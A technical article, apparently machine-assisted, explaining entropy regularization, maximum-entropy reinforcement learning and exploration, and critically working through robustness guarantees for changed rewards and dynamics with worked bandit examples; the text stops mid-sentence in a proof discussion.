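# Entropy regularization, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and exploration as aids to robust transfer

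## Policies, entropy and what counts as transfer

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, acts, and the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. This method has produced strong game players and walking robots, but it is much less reliable at producing agents that still work after their environment changes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies that perform badly on even slightly adjusted versions of the environments they were trained in.

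Several proposed ways to make transfer more robust involve randomness. A designer can reward the agent for acting unpredictably, make it explore more widely during training, or let it keep exploring after training ends. These methods work differently and might protect against different changes, though people tend to group them all under "entropy" or "exploration".

### Why the best policy is usually deterministic

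The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and the dynamics: the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the path that led there doesn't matter. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and the usual goal is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, called the return. (For tasks with no natural end, a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.)

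In an MDP whose state the agent can see, some deterministic policy is always optimal. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) cites this as a textbook result. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that randomizes in $s$ can expect at most a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed the largest of them. So the agent loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest $Q$ in each state. If several actions tie for the largest $Q$, randomizing among them is also optimal.

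This argument assumes that the agent can see the state and that the rewards and dynamics don't change. Acting randomly can increase a finished policy's reward only if one of those assumptions fails. Randomness may still help the agent *learn*, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The entropy bonus

Action entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are in one state:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s).$$

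Entropy is 0 for a deterministic choice, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for a fair coin flip between two actions, and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ for a uniform choice among fifteen buttons. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, an integral replaces the sum and the result can be negative. A uniform choice over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, which is negative when $w < 1$.

Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

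$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right].$$

The entropy coefficient $\alpha$, also called the temperature, sets the weight on the policy's randomness relative to reward. Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the ordinary objective.

With a single state and a single step it is easy to find the best policy exactly. Let action $a$ pay $r_a$ and have probability $p_a$. The task is to maximize $\sum_a p_a r_a - \alpha\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$ while the probabilities sum to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $p_a$ to zero:

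$$r_a - \alpha\ln p_a - \alpha - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $p_a$ gives something proportional to $e^{r_a/\alpha}$, and normalizing gives the softmax policy

$$p_a = \frac{e^{r_a/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{r_b/\alpha}}.$$

The objective is concave in the probabilities, so this is the maximum and not some other stationary point. For two actions that pay 2 and 1, the odds in favour of the better one are $e^{1/\alpha}$ to 1:

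| Entropy coefficient | Probability of the action paying 2 | Probability of the action paying 1 | Expected reward | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.000 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.731 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.525 | 0.692 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the policy is effectively deterministic, and at $\alpha = 10$ it is close to a coin flip. The policy depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to $\alpha$, so multiplying both rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by ten. An entropy coefficient can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

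The bonus also makes the softmax policy spread probability over actions with similar values even when the agent is certain of those values. An agent that has tried both actions a million times and knows their payoffs exactly still takes the worse one 27% of the time at $\alpha = 1$.

### How SAC and PPO use entropy

With many steps, the same formula holds with a "soft" $Q$, the expected sum of future rewards and entropy bonuses, in place of the immediate reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, works this way. One neural network (the critic) estimates the soft $Q$ from a buffer of past experience. Another (the actor) outputs a distribution over actions, usually a Gaussian, and training pulls it towards the one proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that entropy enters the algorithm twice. In the actor's update, it keeps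 the spread of actions from collapsing early. In the value estimates, it raises the value of regions where the agent can act randomly without losing much, so a SAC agent may give up some reward to reach them.

That version of SAC was sensitive to the reward scale, for the reason just given. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward signal. With large rewards, it learned quickly but then became almost deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by having the designer choose an amount of entropy instead of the coefficient $\alpha$. The algorithm maximizes return subject to a minimum average entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$, called the target entropy, and $\alpha$ becomes the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. It rises when the policy's entropy is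 below the target and falls when it is above. In the two-action example, $\alpha$ would settle at 1 for a target of 0.582. If the rewards were multiplied by ten, $\alpha$ would settle at 10 and the policy would stay the same.

The common default for the target is minus the number of action dimensions, according to Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Mind Your Entropy*. For one action that runs from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 is that of a uniform distribution over an interval of width $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, a bit under a fifth of the range. Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the average entropy over the states the agent visits and say explicitly that entropy may vary between them, so Zhan and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they object that the target requires the same randomness in every state. Their stronger objection is that the tuning uses only the entropy of single steps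 and ignores how randomness accumulates over a trajectory. The target can also change during training. The version of SAC in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers it on a schedule, so that the policy grows less random.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the other algorithm that matters here, the entropy term is optional. PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average result from that state. It then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in one round. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added an entropy term to the training objective "to ensure sufficient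 exploration". They used a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari games and left the term out on their main simulated-robot benchmark.

The PPO entropy bonus acts on the states in the current batch and doesn't enter the advantage estimates. It encourages the policy to be more random in states the agent already visits, but doesn't reward the agent for reaching states where it can act randomly with little loss of return. Strictly speaking, PPO with this bonus is entropy-*regularized* rather than full MaxEnt reinforcement learning, so theorems about the MaxEnt objective don't automatically apply to it.

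### Four things called exploration

An action-entropy bonus changes what the agent learns to do, unlike noise added to a finished policy, and the difference matters when some action is dangerous. If the earlier example had a third action with a reward of −100, the softmax policy at a coefficient of 1 would choose it with probability about $e^{-102}$, and the expected reward would stay at 1.731. If a deterministic policy that always picks the action with reward 2 instead had 10% of its choices replaced with uniformly random ones, it would take the −100 action once in thirty tries on average, because uniform noise selects every action with equal probability regardless of its reward. The expected reward would drop to about −1.43.

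State-visitation entropy measures how evenly an agent's time is spread across states, not how random its actions are. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor and can step left or right. Flipping a coin at every step maximizes action entropy, but the agent then needs on the order of 10,000 steps, on average, to get 100 cells down the corridor, because most of its steps cancel. A large bonus for action entropy can therefore keep an agent near the start. An agent that walks steadily to the far end and back is entirely predictable, so its action entropy is zero, yet it covers the cells almost evenly.

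Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more experience would remove, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment itself. A bonus for epistemic uncertainty rewards the agent for going where it lacks data. Designers estimate this uncertainty by counting visits, or by training several networks on the same experience and measuring how far their predictions disagree. Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The standard error on its average payoff is about 0.16 after 10 pulls and about 0.016 after 1,000, but the next pull is still as unpredictable as the first. An epistemic bonus for this machine shrinks toward zero as the pulls add up, while an action-entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient does not fade.

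### Four tests of transfer

"Robust" is as loose a word as "exploration". In the strictest usage an imagined adversary sees the policy and then picks the worst rewards, or the worst dynamics, from a permitted collection called the robust set. The designer wants the policy that does best under this treatment:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r'\in R,\; p'\in P}\ G(\pi;\, r', p'),$$

where $R$ contains the permitted reward functions, $P$ the permitted dynamics, and $G(\pi;\, r', p')$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the rewards are $r'$ and the dynamics $p'$. Changing the rewards and changing the dynamics are separate tests. An adversary with power over rewards can make a favourite action worthless, while one with power over dynamics can make it lead somewhere else, and protection against one need not carry over to the other. Eysenbach and Levine prove that MaxEnt RL has guarantees of this worst-case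 sort, under conditions that turn out to matter a good deal. Any such guarantee covers the robust set and nothing outside it.

Most experiments are more modest. Researchers train a policy under one set of conditions, then test it after changing something specific. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk on flat ground in about two hours of real time. Without further training, it then walked up and down a slope, through an obstacle made of wooden blocks and down some stairs. The researchers credit entropy maximization for this and may well be right, but they report no comparison with a robot trained without entropy and tested on the same obstacles. We therefore can't tell how much the entropy bonus contributed, as opposed to the rest of the algorithm, the robot or the obstacles. The stairs also represent only one of a very large number of possible changes.

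The remaining test is the average return over many new situations. Averages and worst cases can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that scores 10 on 95 levels out of 100 and 0 on the other five has an average of 9.5 and a worst case of 0. A policy that scores 6 on every level has a lower average but a better worst case.

### Contexts, levels and the generalization gap

Averaging over new situations requires defining the family they belong to, usually as a contextual MDP. At the start of each episode the environment draws a context, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can determine the rewards, the dynamics, the starting state and what the agent sees. It might be the friction of a floor, or the random seed from which a game generates a level. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another without further learning. In many benchmarks, and in *Explore-Go*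 (2024), both sets come from the same distribution. The distributions differ when an agent trained in a simulator is tested on a real robot.

Kirk and colleagues define the generalization gap as the expected return on the training contexts minus the expected return on the test contexts. This measure is popular but easy to misread. A policy that chooses actions uniformly at random isn't fitted to any particular level, so when the training and test levels come from one distribution, it should do about equally badly on both and have a gap of about zero. This matters especially for entropy regularization, because a large enough entropy coefficient pushes any policy towards that behaviour. Suppose an agent scores 9 on training levels and 6 on new ones, and a heavy entropy bonus changes the scores to 6 and 5.5. The gap shrinks from 3 to 0.5, even though the agent does worse on both. Kirk and colleagues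 recommend looking at test performance first and treating the gap as a supplement, which seems clearly right.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, the benchmark used most often in this literature. It has 16 simple video games, including a platformer (CoinRun), a maze containing a piece of cheese (Maze), and a maze with locked doors and coloured keys (Heist). A generator builds each level from a seed, which controls the layout and artwork. The agent sees a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions. Most later work follows a protocol that trains the agent on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps at the easy difficulty, then measures its average return on levels drawn from the full distribution, nearly all of which are new to it. The paper also defines a hard version that takes more compute, with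 500 training levels and 200 million steps.

With so few levels, overfitting is severe. In the hard version, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the generalization gap. Cobbe and colleagues' standard PPO agent has an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, so a "plain PPO" baseline on Procgen is usually lightly entropy-regularized. An experiment that raises the coefficient therefore compares a stronger bonus with a weaker one rather than with no bonus.

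### What the agent can't see, and how it acts at test time

The argument for deterministic policies depends on the agent seeing the state. Often it sees only an observation, and different states can produce the same observation. The model is then a partially observed MDP (POMDP).

In a toy example, an agent starts in one of two identical-looking rooms, with equal probability. One room has its exit on the left and the other on the right, and a move in the wrong direction leaves the agent where it was. Among memoryless policies, which look only at the current observation, "always go left" escapes at once half the time and stays stuck forever the other half. A policy that flips a coin at each step always gets out eventually, after two steps on average, so it beats every deterministic memoryless policy. Randomness here substitutes for remembering what has already failed, but an agent with memory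 does better still. It tries left and, if it hasn't moved, goes right, which takes one and a half steps on average.

Limited training data can leave an agent in much the same position as the agent in the two rooms, even when nothing is hidden on screen. This can happen in Procgen, although its games need little or no memory in their default form.

The way an experimenter turns the trained probabilities into actions therefore matters. One option is to sample, so that a policy with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269 takes its second action about a quarter of the time. The other is to always take the most likely action, which makes the same network a deterministic policy. In the example with rewards 2 and 1, this raises the expected reward from 1.731 to 2. In the two rooms, however, a policy that goes left with probability 51% escapes reliably if it samples but fails half the time if it always takes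 the most likely action.

Published results differ on this point. For their benchmark scores, Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean of SAC's action distribution, which for a Gaussian is also its most likely value, and they switched off exploration noise for PPO. *Soft Actor-Critic* reports that the mean generally earns a higher return than sampling, but adds that it isn't in general the action that maximizes return. If an agent trained with an entropy bonus acts deterministically at test time and still copes better with a change, the benefit must come from the bonus's effect on the policy during training.

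## A two-armed bandit whose rewards an adversary can change

A bandit is the simplest reinforcement learning task. It has one state, one step, and a few actions ("arms"), each of which gives a reward. It is useful for showing what an entropy bonus can guarantee when rewards change, because the full argument takes only a few lines.

The guarantee comes from Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and Levine, which covers tasks of any length. Take a finite reward function $r$ and a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. According to the theorem, there is a positive number $\epsilon$ for which

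$$\min_{r'\in R(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r'(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big],$$

where the adversary chooses $r'$ from the robust set

$$R(\pi)=\Big\{r' : \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \ln\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a)-r'(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum over $a$. The left side of the equality is what the policy earns under the worst permitted reward. The right side is the MaxEnt objective with an entropy coefficient of 1. If the two are equal, ordinary MaxEnt training solves a robust problem without simulating an adversary.

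The log-sum-exp in the definition of the set is a smoothed maximum, so the largest exponent dominates it. Each exponent is the amount by which the adversary cuts one action's reward. A big cut therefore uses up the budget $\epsilon$ quickly, while raising a reward frees some of it.

### The one-state derivation

Let $p_a$ be the probability of arm $a$ and $u_a = r_a - r'_a$ the cut to its reward, with a negative cut meaning a raise. The policy earns $\sum_a p_a r_a - \sum_a p_a u_a$, so the adversary wants $\sum_a p_a u_a$ to be as large as its budget allows. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

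$$\ln\sum_a e^{u_a} = \ln\sum_a p_a\,\frac{e^{u_a}}{p_a} \;\ge\; \sum_a p_a\,(u_a-\ln p_a) = \sum_a p_a u_a + \mathcal{H}(p).$$

The left side is at most $\epsilon$, so the expected cut is at most $\epsilon - \mathcal{H}(p)$. The adversary reaches this limit by choosing $u_a = \ln p_a + \epsilon$, which gives

$$\min_{r'}\sum_a p_a r'_a = \sum_a p_a r_a + \mathcal{H}(p) - \epsilon.$$

The adversary reduces rewards most on the arms the policy is most likely to pull. A policy that spreads its probability widely gives the adversary no single good target, which is why the formula has a positive entropy term.

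### The missing constant

This result includes a $-\epsilon$ that the theorem doesn't have. In the bandit, the worst case equals the MaxEnt objective only when $\epsilon = 0$, but $\epsilon$ is positive in the theorem. The discrepancy seems to arise because the proof replaces the budget constraint with a penalty. This leaves the adversary's best choice unchanged, but the minimum then includes the penalty, which equals $\epsilon$.

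The constant matters mainly when the budget is zero. If the adversary changes nothing, every cut is 0 and the log-sum-exp is $\ln n$ for $n$ actions. This exceeds zero whenever there are at least two actions, so the set excludes the original reward. The exponentials can sum to 1 or less only if each of them is below 1, so the adversary has to raise the reward of every action.

Eysenbach and Levine's appendix confirms this reading. In it, they write the robust set as the original reward plus non-negative amounts and give the worst-case reward as $r - \ln\pi$, which is never below $r$ for discrete actions. They also state explicitly in their introduction that MaxEnt RL isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the set's rewards as "not too much smaller" than the original.

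Setting the budget to $\ln n$ fixes this. The original reward is then in the set, and every policy's guarantee drops by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) makes this correction by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform policy, which equals $\ln n - \mathcal{H}(p)$. Training is the same either way, but the worst case now includes rewards that fall. An episode of $T$ steps needs a budget of $T\ln n$. With continuous actions, $\ln n$ becomes the logarithm of the action range's volume, for example $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ for one action between −10 and 10.

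### Rewards of 2 and 1

Eysenbach and Levine's example is a bandit whose arms give rewards of 2 and 1, as in the earlier softmax example. With an entropy coefficient of 1 and an adversary's budget of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the softmax policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Its expected original reward is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582, so its guarantee is $1.731 + 0.582 - 0.693 = 1.62$. The greedy policy, which always pulls the better arm, has an original reward of 2 and zero entropy, so its guarantee is $2 - 0.693 = 1.31$.

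Against the softmax policy, the adversary cuts the first arm by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so that both pay 1.62. The policy then has no reason to prefer either arm and can't gain by changing its probabilities. Against the greedy policy, the adversary cuts the first arm by almost 0.693 and pays for the cut by making the second arm extremely generous. This costs the adversary nothing, because the greedy policy never pulls the second arm. (Strictly, 1.31 is a limit that the adversary can approach but not reach, and the theorem itself excludes policies that give an arm zero probability.)

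The guarantee of 1.62 applies to the softmax policy when it samples its actions. If an engineer trains that policy but always takes its most likely action at test time, it becomes the greedy policy, and the guarantee falls to 1.31.

For a general coefficient $\alpha$, the constraint becomes $\alpha\ln\sum_a e^{u_a/\alpha} \le \alpha\ln n$ and the guarantee is $\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha\mathcal{H}(p) - \alpha\ln n$. The permitted changes scale in proportion to $\alpha$:

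| Entropy coefficient | Limit on a cut to one arm | Softmax policy, original reward | Softmax policy, guarantee | Greedy policy, guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 1.52 | 1.51 | −4.93 |

With a small coefficient, the two policies and their guarantees are almost the same. With a coefficient of 10, the softmax policy loses almost a quarter of the original reward in exchange for protection against enormous changes. The coefficient has to suit the changes the designer expects. Against the largest of these three sets, the policy trained with a coefficient of 1 has a guarantee of only 0.62.

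Eysenbach and Levine conclude the opposite in their appendix, that a higher coefficient *shrinks* the set of rewards around a given $r$, and they call this somewhat surprising. It is true at a budget of zero, where a higher coefficient forces the adversary to raise rewards further. Brekelmans and colleagues show that with the constant restored, a higher coefficient gives a larger set that contains the smaller ones.

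### What the set leaves out

Not every small change to the rewards is in the set. With the budget at $\alpha\ln n$, the average of $e^{u_a/\alpha}$ over the actions can't exceed 1. By Jensen's inequality again, the average cut then can't exceed zero, so the adversary can't lower the average reward of the arms. Every permitted change other than zero raises it. This holds however large the coefficient is.

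The next table applies this to the bandit with a coefficient of 1.

| New payoffs | In the robust set? | Softmax policy earns | Greedy policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (original) | Yes | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 1.62 and 1.62 | Yes | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 and 2.1 | Yes | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| 1 and 2 (swapped) | No | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | No | 1.23 | 1.50 |

With payoffs of 1.5 and 2.1, the second arm is the better one, so the guarantee still holds under some changes to which arm is best. But the set excludes swapping the two payoffs, and it also excludes reversing the task by changing the sign of every reward. The last row shows an even milder change, which lowers both payoffs by 0.5. Both policies lose the same amount, so the greedy one stays ahead, and the softmax policy falls well below its guarantee of 1.62.

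A second example in Eysenbach and Levine's paper also depends on compensating raises. An agent chooses a number between −10 and 10 and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from a preferred action. The adversary moves the preferred action by $\Delta$ and halves the penalty. If the preferred action is well inside the range, the log-sum-exp is about $\Delta^2 + \tfrac12\ln 2\pi$. (The paper adds another $\ln 20$, apparently by mistake, since the integral already covers the whole range of actions.) With a budget of $\ln 20$, the preferred action can move by up to about 1.44, because halving the penalty raises the reward almost everywhere. If the preferred action starts at 0 and the adversary moves it without halving the penalty, the average reward over the range falls, so even the smallest shift is outside the set.

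In tasks with many steps, the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not its individual random choices. Its budget limits the expected total over the states the policy visits, so it can cut rewards deeply in one state if it raises them enough in others. This gives it a wider set of possible reward changes than a separate limit in every state would, but the worst case is no worse. In an episode of fixed length, moving budget from one visited state to another, weighted by how often the policy visits each, does exactly as much damage, so an adversary with a separate limit in each state reaches the same minimum.

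Whether this protection is useful depends on where the reward changes come from. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest applying it when the reward function is itself an estimate, for example one learned from human preferences. Errors that overrate some actions and underrate others can fall within the adversary's set. A general fall in rewards falls outside it, and so does a new penalty on one action without a higher reward for another.

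### Regularizers and their adversaries

The link between entropy and worst cases is older than MaxEnt reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and Levine describe their proof as a simple extension of work by the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid (2004) and by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. Grünwald and Dawid studied games in which a forecaster knows only a few averages, such as the mean roll of a loaded die, and an adversary picks the distribution that fits those averages and is worst for the forecaster. When the forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the safest forecast is the highest-entropy distribution that fits. Ziebart's maximum causal entropy principle extended this approach to sequences of decisions. In 2014 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee analysed a one-step choice against an adversary that alters payoffs, and found that the options end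 up equal, as the arms do in the bandit.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a much broader result. It covers any objective that is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, subject to a technical continuity condition. Maximizing such an objective gives the same value as a problem in which an adversary picks a reward, incurring a penalty that depends on its choice, and the agent responds as well as it can. The result also applies to a bonus for state-visitation entropy, so wide coverage of states can also be read as reward robustness, against a different adversary. For soft actor-critic, the penalty depends on the average of $e^{(r-r')/\alpha}$ over uniformly random actions, in the state where that average is largest. The penalty is zero if the adversary leaves the reward unchanged, so the problem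 with the constant doesn't arise. In the bandit, this adversary also sets both arms' rewards to 1.62.

In the entropy case, every policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, so the fact that the regularized policy is always optimal for it, which Husain and colleagues find striking, means less than it seems to. When both arms give a reward of 1.62, for example, the greedy policy is optimal too. The same is true over many steps, where the adversarial reward has the form $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for some function $V$ of the state, with $s'$ the next state. Along any path these terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, so all policies earn the same. The argument for the softmax policy depends on how much reward it keeps when the adversary can respond to it.

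Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary's choices on a small grid where the agent gets +5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water. In the cell just left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. Stronger regularization protects against larger changes of this kind but lowers the regularized return.

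They also show that a different regularizer can lead to a deterministic policy. For actions worth 1.1 and 0.8, a penalty from the Tsallis family (a generalization of Shannon entropy) gives a best policy that always takes the first action, with a guarantee of 1.05 against the adversary corresponding to that penalty. So protection against changed rewards doesn't always require random actions.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) give the general rule in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. They start with the set of rewards that a designer wants to guard against and derive the regularizer from it, the reverse of Brekelmans and colleagues' approach. When only the rewards are uncertain, the robust problem is equivalent to a regularized one. The regularizer is the most that an adversary restricted to the set can lower each policy's expected reward (the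 set's support function).

Whether random actions help depends on the shape of the set of reward changes available to the adversary. If the adversary can cut each arm's reward independently by up to 0.5, it will cut both, every policy will lose exactly 0.5, and the greedy policy will remain the best. If the adversary can instead move the pair of rewards in any direction by a Euclidean distance of at most $\eta$, a policy that pulls the arms with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ loses $\eta\sqrt{p_1^2+p_2^2}$, which is smallest when it chooses each arm half the time. With rewards of 2 and 1, the greedy policy is still the best up to $\eta = 1$, but at $\eta = 2$ the best policy pulls the first arm only 69% of the time. Random actions therefore help when the adversary must divide a limited total change among the arms and that limit is large compared with the difference between their rewards, but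 not when it can cut each arm independently by the same maximum amount.

Under uncertain dynamics, the adversary can redirect the agent to other states. The damage then depends on how much worse those states are, which the policy's probabilities alone don't determine. Derman and colleagues therefore add a second regularizer based on the value function, which is why they call their MDPs "twice regularized". An action-entropy bonus regularizes only the policy. Eysenbach and Levine address this limitation in their separate theorem about dynamics by changing the reward used in training.

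### Rewards that differ without changing the task

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many rewards in a robust set can be equivalent for the agent. In potential-based reward shaping, for example, a designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward at every step the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode these additions cancel except for a constant, so they don't change the ranking of policies. An algorithm that searches for the worst reward using noisy estimates can move among equivalent rewards without making progress.

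To fix this, they keep one representative of each group of equivalent rewards. They prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, provided that the potential of the starting state is zero. The condition is essential because a worst-case guarantee depends on the size of the returns, not just on how policies rank. For example, adding 0.3 to both arms of a one-step bandit preserves the ranking but raises every policy's return. The redundancy they remove consists of rewards added at one step and subtracted at another.

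For entropy-type sets, Liu and colleagues in practice learn a representative of the training reward and apply ordinary regularized reinforcement learning to it, without running the adversary. They report higher returns than earlier robust methods on all their benchmarks, and smaller losses when the rewards shift. This improves the training of reward-robust agents, but it doesn't enlarge the range of tasks that an entropy bonus covers.

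### Testing the guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. They compared soft actor-critic with SVG-0, which learns a stochastic policy without the MaxEnt objective, and with fictitious play, which here means standard reinforcement learning with an adversarial reward in every update. Soft actor-critic and SVG-0 both did well on the ordinary reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward, in results averaged over five training runs.

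This is weak evidence of robustness to reward changes that an agent might actually meet. The test uses the adversary defined in the theorem, which changes the reward to $r - \ln\pi$. The expected total of that reward is the return plus the policy's entropy, so the test scores each agent on the MaxEnt objective, which soft actor-critic is trained on and SVG-0 isn't. (The match isn't exact, because training used a coefficient of 0.2 and the formula given for the test has a coefficient of 1.) With continuous actions, the penalty on a nearly deterministic policy has no limit. A single Gaussian action with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of about −3.2, so the policy loses about 3.2 points per step on average, however sensible its behaviour. The experiment does show that soft actor-critic can optimize its objective on these tasks, which the theorem assumes.

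A smaller experiment in their appendix is closer to the practical question, because the set of possible rewards doesn't come from the theorem. They created ten five-armed bandit problems and let the adversary choose among five randomly generated reward functions in each. They searched for a training reward whose robust set contained all five, then computed the MaxEnt policy for it. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable worst case, this policy averaged 0.91. Choosing arms uniformly at random scored 0.60, and optimizing for each arm's lowest payoff across the five functions scored 0.56.

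MaxEnt training can protect against a chosen set of rewards, but the designer has to know the set beforehand and train on a reward built for it. Eysenbach and Levine also prove that for any set of rewards, there is a reward for which MaxEnt training gives exactly the most robust policy. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so the designer must already know that policy to write the reward down.

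## A pushing robot that meets a new obstacle: changes in dynamics

A simulated robot arm has to push a puck to a goal. The table is clear during training, but at test time Eysenbach and Levine add a barrier of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the direct path about halfway to the goal. A policy from standard reinforcement learning always pushes the puck along the same route, and the puck almost always hits the barrier. A MaxEnt policy has learned many routes and often gets the puck past the barrier.

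The rewards stay the same here, so the bandit's protection against changed rewards doesn't apply. The barrier changes the dynamics, so the same push from the same position now has a different result. Eysenbach and Levine offer a theorem about changed dynamics, but their simpler explanation, that some of the routes remain open, is more convincing.

### The guarantee and its missing constant

Theorem 4.2 covers tasks with $T$ steps and positive rewards. To get a policy that earns a high reward $r$ under altered dynamics, the designer has to run MaxEnt training on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

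$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(p(\cdot\mid s,a)).$$

The logarithm gives more weight to low rewards, so a fall from 2 to 1 matters as much as a fall from 200 to 100. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favours parts of the environment that are already unpredictable, where an adversary should find less to exploit. If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, computing it requires a good model of the dynamics, which Eysenbach and Levine list as a limitation.

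The adversary may replace the training dynamics $p$ with any dynamics $p'$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_a\sum_{s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{p'(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big]\le\epsilon,$$

with integrals in place of the sums when states and actions are continuous. The ratio is large when the new dynamics make a formerly likely transition rare. The expectation runs over the states that the policy visits in training, but in each of those states the sum includes every action, even one that the policy never takes. The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

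Write $J(\pi;p,r)$ for the MaxEnt objective with an entropy coefficient of 1. The theorem's bound is

$$\min_{p'}J(\pi;p',r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\ln T\big).$$

For discrete actions, the budget $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's total action entropy over an episode (Lemma 4.3). Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a larger entropy coefficient gives a larger robust set, and that the target entropy in soft actor-critic sets a minimum size for that set.

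The bound fails in a problem with one state, one step and two actions that each give a reward of 1, under a policy that picks each action half the time. The agent can only stay where it is, so the adversary cannot change the dynamics. The pessimistic reward is $\ln 1 + 0 = 0$ and the action entropy is $\ln 2$, so the right side of the bound is $e^{\ln 2}=2$. The left side is $1+\ln 2\approx 1.69$, which is smaller.

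The proof in the paper's appendix has three steps, and the error is in the second. It starts by writing the return under the new dynamics as an average over trajectories from the old ones, each weighted by how much more or less likely the new dynamics make it. Two applications of Jensen's inequality then give

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{p'}\Big[\sum_t r\Big]\ge\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t\frac{1}{T}\ln r-\sum_t\ln\frac{p}{p'}\Big]+\ln T.$$

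The last sum acts like a cut in rewards, which turns the problem into the one from the bandit. The second step replaces the adversary's budget with a penalty and loses the constant $\epsilon$, as the proof for rewards does. The third step turns the penalty into the entropy of the action and the next state. With the constant restored, the result is

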